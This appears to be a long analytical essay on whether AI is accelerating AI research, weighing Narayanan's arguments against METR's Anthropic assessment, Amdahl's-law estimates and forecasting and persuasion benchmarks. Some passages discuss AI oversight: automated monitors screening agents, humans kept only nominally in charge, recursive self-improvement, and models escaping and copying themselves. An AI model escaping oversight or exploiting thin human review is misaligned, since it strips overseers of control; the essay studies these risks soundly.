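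Another of Narayanan's points looks stronger after the proof. He argued in the keynote that human understanding is central to the purpose of science, and predicted new jobs for people who extract that understanding from AI's solutions. Mathematicians now know that the Riemann hypothesis is true, but they don't yet have an explanation that a person can follow.

His claim about judging research directions also still holds. Riemann posed the question, and generations of mathematicians had already decided it was worth answering. No program can check whether a conjecture will be fruitful or a line of research deserves a year of work, the way Lean can check whether a proof is correct.

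The proof does expose a weakness in how Narayanan linked creativity to verification. He treated creativity as unverifiable, but a proof that took great creativity to find can still be checked mechanically. If every task that AI succeeds at is labeled verifiable afterward, the distinction can't predict much. It would be more useful to ask how much time and computing it takes to check each attempt, and how reliable the check is. A proof checker gives a definite answer, whereas a new training method may need many GPU hours to test, and the result will still be partly due to chance. That difference could explain why AI proved the Riemann hypothesis in the same autumn that agents achieved only 15% of the gains from one human invention in machine learning.

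This is also the main weakness in Patel's argument that AI research will follow mathematics. Some AI research has clear measures of success that are fairly easy to apply, and TasteVal makes rapid automation of that part more plausible. But the Riemann proof is much weaker evidence that agents can decide what a company should work on next.

### Whether developers can train models to have better judgment

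In the shadow evaluations, the reviewing subagents found many of the flaws that the human experts later found, but the research agents couldn't fix them. If AI can recognize good research more easily than it can produce it, developers could improve the agents by using AI reviews as a reward in training, and some open-ended work would become verifiable in practice.

Kirgis and colleagues consider this possible but point out that both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. The reviews also mixed the most serious flaws with many small ones, and the agents treated them all as similarly important.

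Human judgments could provide the reward instead, if people agreed enough about what good research looks like. Anthropic built a test called TASTE from 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals for which experienced researchers agreed on the better one. Anthropic still estimates that another researcher would agree with the test's answer only 77% of the time. A model could learn from such judgments, but they are much less reliable than a proof checker, and a proposal that researchers like may turn out badly.

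Agents may not need this kind of judgment to speed up AI development. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much progress at the leading companies depends on open-ended research and how much comes from improving well-defined measures. If most of it comes from improving those measures, agents that would fail another shadow evaluation could still make a large difference.

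## Does automating tasks speed up the whole of AI development?

An AI company could manage with agents that lack judgment if its staff supplied the judgment and the agents did everything else. How much faster the company would progress depends on how much of the work agents can take over and how long people need for the rest.

In September 2026 Anthropic published a chart of how much work Claude had taken over, and some readers saw it as a sign that an intelligence explosion was near. Narayanan welcomed the data but wrote in a Substack note that he didn't think the chart showed that an explosion or superintelligence was close.

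### What the chart measures

Most published tests measure what a finished model can do. Anthropic's chart describes how the company makes its models, by grading its research and development work according to Claude's role in it. A Korean summary by 박정환 (2026), *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*, gives the figures for August 2026, which work out as follows:

| Level | Claude's role | Share of the work |
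|---|---|---|
| 5 | Works fully autonomously | 0% |
| 4 | Leads | 26% |
| 3 | Collaborates with people | Over 64% |
| 1 and 2 | Plays a smaller part | Under 10% |

Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, writes that when AI leads, it makes more of the consequential decisions, such as which direction the research should take. By that description, level 4 includes some of the judgment that agents lacked in the Princeton group's research trials.

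An AI model assigns the grades, so outsiders would have to check that model before relying on them. Anthropic also had a reason to welcome a high figure, since days earlier its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on the leading companies to slow down, partly because AI had begun to build its own successors.

Narayanan finds it a bit unclear what level 5 would look like. He thinks it means full autonomy on individual tasks, not an AI system that builds its successor. If so, the chart could reach 100% at level 5 without Anthropic having achieved recursive self-improvement.

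Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and plausibly comes close to full automation by the end of that year.

### From delegating tasks to an intelligence explosion

Narayanan objects that such readings run together six different things: delegating tasks, automating tasks, automating a whole process, making faster progress, recursive self-improvement and an intelligence explosion. None of them guarantees the next. He explains only some of the gaps in the note, but something could go wrong at each of the five steps:

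1. An engineer who delegates a task may still have to explain it, correct Claude halfway through and check the result. With level 5 at 0%, people were still involved in all of Anthropic's research work.
2. A company could automate every task it can describe and still need people to notice what needs doing and fit the results together. Narayanan expects this work to remain a human bottleneck.
3. An automated process may produce more experiments without producing more discoveries, or the company may not have enough chips to run them.
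4. A company can progress faster because AI helps its staff, and yet be unable to improve its models without them.
5. Even if AI builds its own successors, each improvement may be harder to find than the last, in which case progress would not keep accelerating.

The list is a good guide to what a forecaster has to establish, but it doesn't show that an explosion is unlikely. If each of the five steps had an 80% chance of following from the one before, the chance of getting from delegation to an explosion would still be about one in three.

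### Why writing all the code did not transform software

Narayanan expects no sudden change as the share of work that Claude leads approaches 100%, because of what happened in software. He recalls that in 2025 many people hoped or feared that output would explode once AI wrote nearly all the code. They thought companies would build their own programs and drop their software suppliers, and that software engineers would become obsolete.

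Many companies and teams have since roughly reached that point, and they still need engineers. Narayanan says that they ship software moderately faster but that the benefit to users is unclear. Teams are still learning about the drawbacks, which include poorer code, harder maintenance and burnout. He expects AI research to follow the same pattern by default, though he says this is not guaranteed.

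In the keynote, published in AI as Normal Technology, he explained the result by dividing software engineering into three layers:

- Decide: find out what customers need, write the specification and plan the work.
- Execute: write and debug the code.
- Deliver: understand the code well enough to answer for it, test it, fit it into customers' systems and maintain it.

He said AI is compressing only the middle layer, which was "maybe one-third" of the work to begin with.

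### How much a partial speedup can achieve

Amdahl's law shows why that fraction matters so much. Suppose a project takes one year, and AI makes a share s of the work k times as fast. The rest still takes 1 − s of a year, and the faster part now takes s/k. The overall speedup is the old time divided by the new time:

speedup = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

If AI makes a third of the work in a one-year project 100 times as fast, the project takes 0.667 + 0.003 = 0.67 years, a speedup of about 1.5 times. If AI makes nine tenths of the work 100 times as fast, the project takes 0.1 + 0.009 = 0.109 years, a speedup of about 9 times.

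| Share of the work sped up | That work goes 10 times as fast | 100 times as fast | Takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| One half | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| Nine tenths | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

In the first row, agents that code ten times better add almost nothing, but moving down a column makes a far larger difference. Narayanan and the forecasters could therefore agree about how fast Claude writes code and still expect different futures, because they disagree about what share of the work AI can speed up and whether that share will keep growing.

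Narayanan puts the share of software work that AI could automate at a third. Favaro and Clark suggest that choosing a direction is a single-digit percentage of the work at Anthropic and that Claude could handle the rest, which would be more than nine tenths.

The share can also shrink. Narayanan thinks the decide and deliver layers are growing as AI shortens the middle one, since someone has to plan and take responsibility for all the extra code. If those two layers grew by half, they would take as long as the whole project used to, and the company would save no time.

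Favaro and Clark have evidence that Claude is taking on less clearly defined work. On Anthropic's most open-ended coding tasks, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like, Claude succeeded 76% of the time in May 2026, 50 percentage points more than six months earlier. In one case, after a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude a little text and access to the computers. Claude traced the fault to an obscure debugging setting in about two hours. The work would normally have taken two to three days.

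Another copy of Claude judged these successes, and debugging belongs to the middle layer, which Narayanan already expects AI to compress. The figures are better evidence that AI is completing the automation of that layer than that it is starting to automate the other two.

### Two studies of programmers' output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered developers to double their output with AI. They doubled their number of pull requests (proposed code changes), and the share that the firm later reverted did not rise.

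The doubling in pull requests could be consistent with Narayanan's estimate. Speeding up a third of the work can't raise total output by more than half, but pull requests don't measure finished products. If the doubling reflects only faster coding, the formula gives an overall speedup of 1.2. The developers could also have partly met the order they were given by splitting their work into smaller changes. The steady share of reverted changes is some evidence that quality didn't fall, but it doesn't show whether the changes got smaller.

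Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity*. Downloads did not rise to match.

These numbers fit Narayanan's account well. If coding is a third of the work and becomes 2.8 times as fast, the formula predicts 27% more releases. The match is partly luck, since 180% is the top of a range and one release can contain much more than another. Still, he gave the one-third figure only as a rough guess, and the study supports it better than anything he cites in the keynote.

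Automation may speed up AI research more or less than it speeds up ordinary software development. A researcher doesn't have to fit every experiment into a customer's systems, so the deliver layer may be smaller. But experiments also need computing time, which faster programming doesn't shorten.

### When extra code is worth something

Amdahl's law gives the speedup for a fixed amount of work, but in practice people also do more of the tasks that have become faster. In April 2026, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors at Anthropic by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Favaro and Clark present this as work that would not have happened without AI.

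The fixes had some value, so a formula that leaves them out gives too low an estimate. But engineers had presumably left such work undone because other things mattered more, so it was worth less than four years of an engineer's normal work.

The estimated speedup varies considerably with the assumptions. Anthropic's engineers now add eight times as much code as they did in 2024. If coding was a third of their work and they changed nothing else, Amdahl's law gives an overall speedup of 1.4 times. Thomas Kwa of METR argues in a July 2026 entry in METR's *Notes* that, under standard economic assumptions, the same eightfold increase implies that coding agents alone have made individual researchers more than twice as productive.

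### Whether people will remain a bottleneck

Narayanan hopes humans will remain a bottleneck in AI development, and considers this essential for staying in control. He thinks people can oversee AI without checking every task, as long as they step in at enough points in the process.

Anthropic's oversight figures suggest that this kind of control need not slow the agents much. In August, about 30,000 agents were active at once on the company's most-used platform. Automated monitors screened the agents' actions and blocked 0.002% of those actions, while people reviewed about 50 cases a week. A company could therefore keep people formally in charge while having them review very little of what the agents do. Each company partly decides how much human work remains, and competition gives it a reason to keep that amount small.

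### The production-progress paradox

Another of Narayanan's objections would apply even if AI did all the work. He writes that individual scientists have become more productive while science as a whole has slowed by most measures. He calls this the "production-progress paradox."

He argues that the paradox arises because a university can count papers immediately but may need decades to learn which ones mattered, so scientists aim for the wrong thing. He expects AI to make this worse, because people who use the same few models will gradually come up with similar ideas. He regards the paradox as a deeper problem than the poor judgment of today's agents, which he thinks developers might soon correct.

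This claim has weaker support than his account of software. Forecasters already have another explanation for a slowdown, which is that the easy discoveries come first. If they are right, scientists may be working on the right things, and a much larger AI workforce would still speed up discovery. The paradox is also a problem for Narayanan, because if nobody can measure true progress until long afterward, he can't be very sure that it has slowed recently.

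In TasteVal, models' choice of experiments improved much faster than the quality of their final results. This somewhat resembles the paradox, but the tasks all had definite scores, so the models were not optimizing the wrong measure. The gap may have arisen because the last improvements were the hardest.

An AI company also has advantages that science as a whole lacks. A single management team can drop a line of work, and staff find out within months whether the next model is better. But everyone at Anthropic uses Claude, so if sharing models makes people's ideas more alike, the effect should be strong there. Narayanan suspects it is too early to tell whether the paradox will hurt companies that rely on AI-led research.

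### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR tried to measure the result directly and published its assessment on November 5, 2026, several weeks after Narayanan's note. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. They held around fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute (the computing used to train models), staff numbers and use of AI.

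METR had unusually deep access. It says it also saw measurements from the main stages of training, Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI was speeding up its work, and forecasts for a future model. But Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the rate were near 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

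The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which includes internal models. METR compared how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025:

| Basis of the estimate | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of Anthropic's index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways of analyzing it | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
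| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

A pace of 1.9 means that Anthropic progressed nearly twice as fast as before. METR gives two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at Anthropic's released models could conclude that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept the same pace. That conclusion is much harder to defend once the unreleased models are included, but outsiders can't test those models.

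### How much of the acceleration METR credits to AI

METR guesses that AI is responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. It thinks other factors probably contributed to the initial rise in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

Bot Mutiny reports that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training. Researchers told METR they saw "signs of life" and that such contributions might come soon. So Anthropic apparently doubled its pace while people were still needed in the most important work.

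If AI supplied 80% of the increase from 1 to 2, it alone raised the pace to about 1.8. Under Amdahl's law, AI would have to speed up at least 44% of the work to do that, even if its part took no time. That is more than the third that Narayanan estimated for software, and speeding up a third of the work could yield at most 1.5. But METR's range is wide. At its lower figure of 1.3, AI's contribution would be about 1.24, which AI could achieve by speeding up a fifth of the work.

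Karthik Tadepalli disputes the 80%. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026), he argues that researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more of it. This is separate from the computing that goes into training the main models. He uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research:

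software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If AI quadruples the effective labor and nothing else changes, progress becomes about 2.1 times as fast (4^0.55). If the company also quadruples its research computing, progress becomes four times as fast. An observer who knew only about the added labor would credit AI with the whole fourfold speedup. Tadepalli attributes less than half of Anthropic's acceleration to AI after accounting for growth in research computing.

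A company can copy an automated AI researcher in moments, but it has to buy or build more chips. If the feedback loop needs both to speed up AI development, a chip shortage could slow the loop even while the automated researchers keep improving.

### How a tenfold speedup can become a twofold one

Doubling overall progress may require a much larger gain for the people doing the research, and Cotra (2026) estimates the size of that gain in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

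Her argument has three steps:

1. Models improve through larger training runs and through better methods. If only the methods are improving faster, they must more than double their pace to double the total. For instance, if methods used to supply half the progress, they must now improve three times as fast.
2. Finding better methods takes both labor and computing for experiments. Cotra treats the two as equally important, which makes the pace proportional to the square root of labor when computing stays on its old path. Methods that improve two to three times as fast therefore need four to nine times as much labor.
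3. Faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner, so researchers need more and more help to maintain the new pace. After several months of this, Cotra puts the necessary gain at perhaps ten times.

She stresses that the number is very uncertain. It is also sensitive to METR's estimate. If the true acceleration is 1.3 times and methods previously supplied half the progress, the first two steps give a labor gain of only about 2.6 times. The gain could also be smaller if Tadepalli is right about research computing.

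Anthropic's staff informally report a roughly twelvefold gain, which Cotra finds encouraging for her estimate, but this is weak confirmation. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) said that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its sample size and how it framed the questions.

A tenfold gain is also a stronger claim than it sounds. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a fourfold gain means that AI helps the company as much as if its staff did everything four times as fast, including meetings, thinking and writing. Coding four times as fast would be a much smaller gain. The post calls even a fourfold gain very unlikely for the models Anthropic had at the time.

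If Cotra's estimate is roughly right, Narayanan's one-third figure does not describe Anthropic's researchers, because they could become ten times as productive only if AI sped up at least nine tenths of their work. But Narayanan's distinction between automating tasks and making faster progress would still be important, since it took a tenfold gain in labor to double the pace of progress.

### What Anthropic removed from the assessment

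Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR says the company removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and that Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could help other developers move faster. The redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

The hidden evidence may not settle the matter. METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own staff and Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain about it.

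Readers therefore have to decide how far to trust METR. It took no payment from Anthropic, though it received free use of Claude, mostly for analyzing data. One team member had declined a job offer from the company, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledges that it could lose access in future if it criticizes the redactions. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between safety and capabilities.

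Those facts give some reason to suspect that METR would be gentle with Anthropic, but less reason to think it exaggerated the acceleration. Mowshowitz says the METR team had not expected the acceleration to be substantial.

In August, Anthropic reported publicly that AI had sped up its research a good deal but had not yet doubled the pace, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). In the private version of its report, Anthropic's central estimate was just under a twofold speedup, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's main indicators. The wording mattered because Anthropic treats a doubling due to AI as a warning threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

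Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, and Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no strong diminishing returns. These findings bear more directly on Narayanan's argument than the rest of the assessment does, but outsiders can't check them because the reasons behind them aren't public.

### Whether the assessment refutes Narayanan

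The assessment seriously challenges the expectation that AI research will closely follow the software precedent. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found 30% more releases, whereas METR found that model scores were rising about twice as fast. Anthropic achieved the faster rise when Claude led only about a quarter of its research work, which makes it harder to be confident that having Claude lead the rest will make little difference.

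However, Narayanan's main prediction is still untested. He expects no discontinuity as the share of work that AI leads approaches 100%, and a doubled pace when that share is 26% is not a discontinuity. He also grants that AI capabilities are rising fast, so faster growth in scores does not by itself contradict his view.

The measure is open to Narayanan's general objections to benchmarks. METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, and METR considers the link to broader ability uncertain. Many of the benchmarks in Anthropic's index are also close to saturation. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, which is broader than what METR measured.

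But this objection is weaker for AI research than for law or medicine. The feedback loop depends on AI getting better at AI research, and much of that work is writing code and running experiments toward a measurable goal. An index of well-specified tasks could therefore be a fair guide to whether a model can help build the next one, even if it is a poor guide to whether a model can replace a lawyer.

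An explosion would also require the pace to keep rising, but METR's headline figure compares only two periods. A company that had doubled its pace once and then held steady would produce the same figure as one that was still accelerating. The AI Futures team assumed further increases when it used the estimate to move its forecasts earlier. Cotra likewise presents her most dramatic conclusion, superintelligence within a year, as a naive extrapolation that holds if the acceleration compounds. Her third step does give some reason to expect AI's contribution to grow, since researchers would need more and more help just to keep the present pace.

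Anthropic's chart should make the disagreement easier to test. Suppose Claude leads most of the company's research by the end of 2027. If people still do the slowest part of the work, as Narayanan expects, Anthropic's pace should level off not far above today's. If the human part keeps shrinking, the pace should be several times higher and still rising. Anthropic says it plans to give evaluators from several outside organizations access to its internal data so they can monitor figures like these.

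## Would self-improving AI lead to superintelligence or mass automation?

Even if a company removed people from AI research and its models built their own successors, Narayanan thinks neither superintelligence nor the automation of most jobs would automatically follow. Some forecasters expect superintelligence soon after that point, and the automation of most jobs soon after superintelligence. In the ICML keynote, published in AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan called the assumption that these would follow automatically "a little bit silly."

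### Four kinds of progress

Narayanan separates four things that people often treat as one, and argues that none of them implies any of the others:

| Kind of progress | What it means |
|---|---|
| Recursive self-improvement | AI systems build their own successors |
| Humanlike AI | AI matches people across a range of mental abilities, including creativity |
| Economically transformative AI | AI can do a wide range of valuable work and reshapes the economy |
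| Superintelligence | AI far surpasses people |

People use "artificial general intelligence" for both humanlike AI and economically transformative AI, which adds to the confusion. Narayanan compares this to a voyage to Hawaii. One name for the island chain is enough while the ship is far away, but the crew needs a name for each island as they get closer.

Self-improvement, superintelligence and mass automation are in some ways easy to separate. Narayanan thinks existing AI could transform the economy over a couple of decades even if the models stopped improving, so that transformation wouldn't require self-improvement. Self-improvement in its most modest form is only automated tuning, which might produce just a faster and cheaper version of the same model.

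Narayanan's claim that self-improvement doesn't imply humanlike AI holds less clearly for the most ambitious form of self-improvement, in which AI replaces the whole worldwide community of AI researchers. A system that could do that would already have much of what he means by humanlike AI. His claim is therefore strongest for the modest form, which worries forecasters least.

Forecasters can also accept the distinctions and still expect all four. Lifland and colleagues give separate dates for a superhuman AI researcher and for AI that dominates experts in every field. They think the first would cause the second, because an automated researcher could work on whatever was missing. Given Narayanan's list, they need to defend that step, but the list doesn't show that it is unlikely.

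### Why he expects no sudden loss of jobs

Narayanan said in the keynote that there is "no world" in which a decision in an AI company's laboratory puts everyone out of work. He thinks the slow steps of adoption, rather than a lack of capability, hold back the economic gains. These steps include changing regulations that forbid some productive uses of AI, often for good reasons. He expects people to deal with these obstacles gradually and doesn't expect any model release to remove them.

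He also argues that automating tasks often creates work. If AI makes workers ten times as productive, an employer needs a tenth as many for the same output, but just as many as before if demand also grows tenfold. Cash machines made bank branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them and employed more tellers. Geoffrey Hinton predicted about a decade ago that radiologists would be nearly extinct within five years, but their numbers have grown. AI translation came close to human quality at about the same time, and the number of human translators has stayed roughly stable.

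In all these cases, people kept part of the job. The new branches needed tellers for whatever the machines couldn't do. If AI could also learn the remaining parts, employers would meet higher demand with more computing instead of more employees. The examples are therefore good evidence about partial automation, but weak evidence about what would happen if self-improvement produced AI that could do every part of most jobs.

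### Limits that lie outside the laboratory

Narayanan argues that the hard part of developing a treatment is the clinical trials, which often take 10 to 15 years and thousands of patients. Many people expect superintelligence to cure cancer, but faster thinking doesn't make a patient's disease progress faster, so researchers would still have to wait to see whether a treatment works.

This is a strong argument against cures arriving within months, but a weaker one against rapid medical progress in general. Trials of different drugs can run at the same time. If AI found drugs that were much more likely to work, far more trials would succeed, even if each took as long as before.

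His second example is the weather. The atmosphere is chaotic, which means that tiny errors in measuring its present state grow until they ruin the forecast. Suppose the errors double every two days, so that an initial error e₀ becomes

e(t) = e₀ × 2^(t/2)

after t days. Making the measurements 1,000 times as precise would then extend a useful forecast by about 20 days, because 1,000 is roughly ten doublings. Extending it by a year would take about 183 doublings, or measurements some 10⁵⁵ times as precise. No amount of intelligence could make up for that.

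Narayanan says a surprising number of tasks resemble weather prediction, and that people are already close to the limit on them. The mathematics of chaos supports the existence of a limit, but doesn't show how close people are to it. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), which describes training language models to forecast, accepts that the predictability of social systems has a limit but notes that nobody knows where it is.

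On most tasks that aren't close to such a limit, he thinks people are held back by their learning and tools, not their biology. Someone from the ancient world would find today's people superintelligent, although human brains have changed little since then. AI is one of people's tools, so better AI makes people more capable too. He therefore sees a race between people who use AI and AI systems that act alone, and he thinks people can win it.

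But better AI helps people stay ahead only while they add something the AI lacks. If the AI's judgment became better than a person's in every part of a task, involving the person would only slow it down. Narayanan expects people to keep contributing judgment and a sense of direction, so this argument depends on his doubts about machine creativity.

### The test in forecasting

Narayanan and Kapoor turned the idea of inherent limits into a prediction in their 2025 essay. They expect few real-world tasks on which AI will outperform people as dramatically as it does in chess. On many others, they think people are already near the "irreducible error," the part of the error that comes from chance in the events themselves. They named two examples:

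- AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people work in teams and have simple software to help them.
- AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own self-interest.

In 2025 the forecasting prediction looked safe. The forecasting platform Metaculus runs tournaments in which a team of the best AI bots competes against a team of professional forecasters. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bot team's average score against the professionals, where zero would be a tie:

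| Tournament | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The bots fell further behind in the first half of 2025, but within a year they had almost caught up. The difference in the summer tournament was far too small to be statistically significant (p = 0.935), so it can't show which team was better. Individual professionals still took the top four places on the combined leaderboard and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten in the spring.

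Similarly, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in July 2026, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, that it could no longer distinguish several AI systems' accuracy from that of superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models.

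The human forecasts in that comparison date from 2024, and the institute uses a statistical adjustment to compare them with AI forecasts on newer questions. Good Judgment, the superforecasters' company, complained in *Not So Fast* that the AI systems keep improving while the human baseline stays the same. The company has an obvious interest in the result, but the institute agrees that its adjustment becomes less reliable over time and planned a new round of human forecasts for the fall. The Metaculus tournaments avoid this problem because people and bots compete in the same season.

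A second weakness of ForecastBench is that, for some questions, it gives forecasters the current price on a prediction market, where people bet on the answer. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, found that 442 of the 527 forecasters with enough results to test had done worse than that price. None had clearly beaten it once he allowed for the some who would do so by luck, so a program that simply repeated the price would have looked excellent.

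Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people still holds in December 2026, but barely. The evidence fits a tie better than a win for either side. The bots' scores should now level off if people are near the limit, but the prediction will have failed if the bots move clearly ahead over the next few tournaments.

Some forecasters have changed their minds. Robert de Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, wrote in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he reported that they were close to doing so and that a bot was leading another Metaculus contest.

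AI forecasters may also be worse at other kinds of question. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that about a year earlier, AI forecasters did much worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Experts told him they still thought the best human forecasters were ahead. Both people and AI have underestimated AI progress. In summer 2026, top forecasters of both kinds gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year.

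AI that only matches human forecasters would matter more for jobs than the prediction suggests. Alexander points out that hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. An equally accurate AI system that is much faster and cheaper could take most of their work. Irreducible error would limit how good AI can become at a task, but not how cheaply it can do it.

### The test in persuasion

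A test of the persuasion prediction would have to compare AI with trained people, such as professional salespeople, and measure whether listeners acted against their own interests. An experiment in which a chatbot changes people's opinions about a policy doesn't test the prediction, because people usually lose nothing by changing their minds. Researchers could ethically run a proper test only with small stakes.

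The other evidence is indirect. Reports of "AI psychosis" don't compare AI with a skilled human manipulator. There had been no wave of AI election manipulation by September 2025, but this may reflect who tried it more than how persuasive AI is.

As with forecasting, AI could be important in persuasion without being better at it than people. A trained con artist can talk to only a few victims at a time, while an equally persuasive AI system could talk to millions, so fraud could increase enormously even if the prediction is correct.

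### Alexander's reply

Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, replied to the 2025 essay with *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, written for the AI Futures Project. He and his colleagues accept that some error is irreducible but see no reason for the limit to be at the human level. They don't think there is a single human level, because the best person in a city usually outperforms the best person in a village, and better tools keep raising the record.

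They illustrate this with forecasting. Someone looking for the limit of forecasting ability would have chosen professional pundits in 1980, individual superforecasters in 2010, and teams of superforecasters later, but something better came along each time.

This responds directly to Narayanan's argument and shows that he and Kapoor didn't adequately justify where they put the limit. But past improvements don't show how much room for improvement is left. Alexander and his colleagues concede that forecasting was a well-chosen example and that there may be little room left.

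Alexander and his colleagues also challenge the idea that the outside world sets the pace at which AI can learn. Narayanan and Kapoor's example was self-driving cars, which took two decades. Alexander and his colleagues reply that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and that some are passable after 10 or 20 hours. They conclude that cars took so long because today's AI needs far more data than a person does, and that better AI might not. The comparison is a little unfair, since a teenager has already spent 16 years learning how people and objects move, but it does show that two decades isn't a fixed minimum.

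The essay claims that self-improvement would be gradual. The reply agrees that there would be no sudden jump, but argues that progress can be smooth and still very fast.

Much of the rest concerns adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor had used hospitals and courts as examples of caution. Alexander and his colleagues think the boldest users will determine how fast AI spreads, and they cite a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, often without their institutions' involvement. The study is good evidence that people can adopt AI without waiting for their employer to reorganize. But it is weak evidence about automation, because a doctor who asks a chatbot for a second opinion has not been replaced by it.

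The adopters that matter most in their scenario are the AI companies, the government and the military. The two sides are partly discussing different outcomes, because a few reckless organizations could be enough to cause a catastrophe, but automating most of the economy would require millions of ordinary firms to change how they work. The AI Futures Project connects the two by suggesting that a company with superintelligence could use it to influence officials and cut red tape. If that worked, AI could influence some of the limits that Narayanan treats as external to it. Narayanan and Kapoor's guide describes many limits on AI's power as ones that "are (and should be)" outside the systems, so they are counting partly on institutions to keep those limits in place.

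### Cotra on progress that stays inside the companies

In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, published in April 2025, Ajeya Cotra and Narayanan discussed what would happen if AI companies hardly tried to sell useful agents. Cotra worried that the companies might earn just enough to keep going and use their AI mainly to speed up research toward superintelligence. The public would then see few warning signs until very capable systems arrived at the same time.

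Narayanan thought self-improving AI was unlikely to lead to superintelligence or mass automation because he believed AI must learn much of what it needs to know from real use. An agent that books travel, for example, has to encounter the unusual cases that arise in real bookings, where its mistakes cost money. Cotra suggested that AI might instead learn general skills from games, code and simulations, then need only a little real-world experience. For example, an AI that had practiced on ten million video games might need 10,000 examples of legal work instead of ten million.

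They agreed that this was an important disagreement and that evidence could settle it. Narayanan suggested the first of the results below as one that would shift his views, and when Cotra proposed the other three, he agreed that they would too:

- An AI system learns a messy real-world skill, such as planning a wedding or drafting a legal complaint after talking to the client, almost entirely in a laboratory.
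- A small team builds an agent that is reliable enough to do shopping, even if it is too slow and expensive to sell.
- A general-purpose assistant that people want to use for email and travel works without special preparation by 2026.
- Records from inside AI companies show staff quickly handing broad responsibilities to AI, including team leadership and spending decisions.

Narayanan said the last of these would "substantially change" his views. Anthropic's chart shows some movement in that direction, since Claude led about a quarter of the company's research and development work in August 2026. But the test Cotra proposed went beyond research to include control over significant sums of money, so the chart covers only part of it.

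Cotra also noticed that she and Narayanan were often answering different questions. Narayanan was asking when AI would have replaced people in every job, which depends on the slowest adopters, such as medicine and law. Cotra wanted to know where AI would first cause an explosive change, so she looked at the fastest adopters, including criminals. Narayanan could therefore be right that mass automation will take decades, even if Cotra is right that a disaster could happen much sooner.

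Cotra and Narayanan disagreed less about how to respond to such dangers. Cotra asked Narayanan what he would do if a trial showed that AI could help random high-school students make smallpox. He preferred to control the materials needed to make a virus, but he accepted that some kind of pause might be justified if the evidence was strong and it would really keep the ability from attackers. He also thinks safety plans should assume that every model can escape and copy itself.

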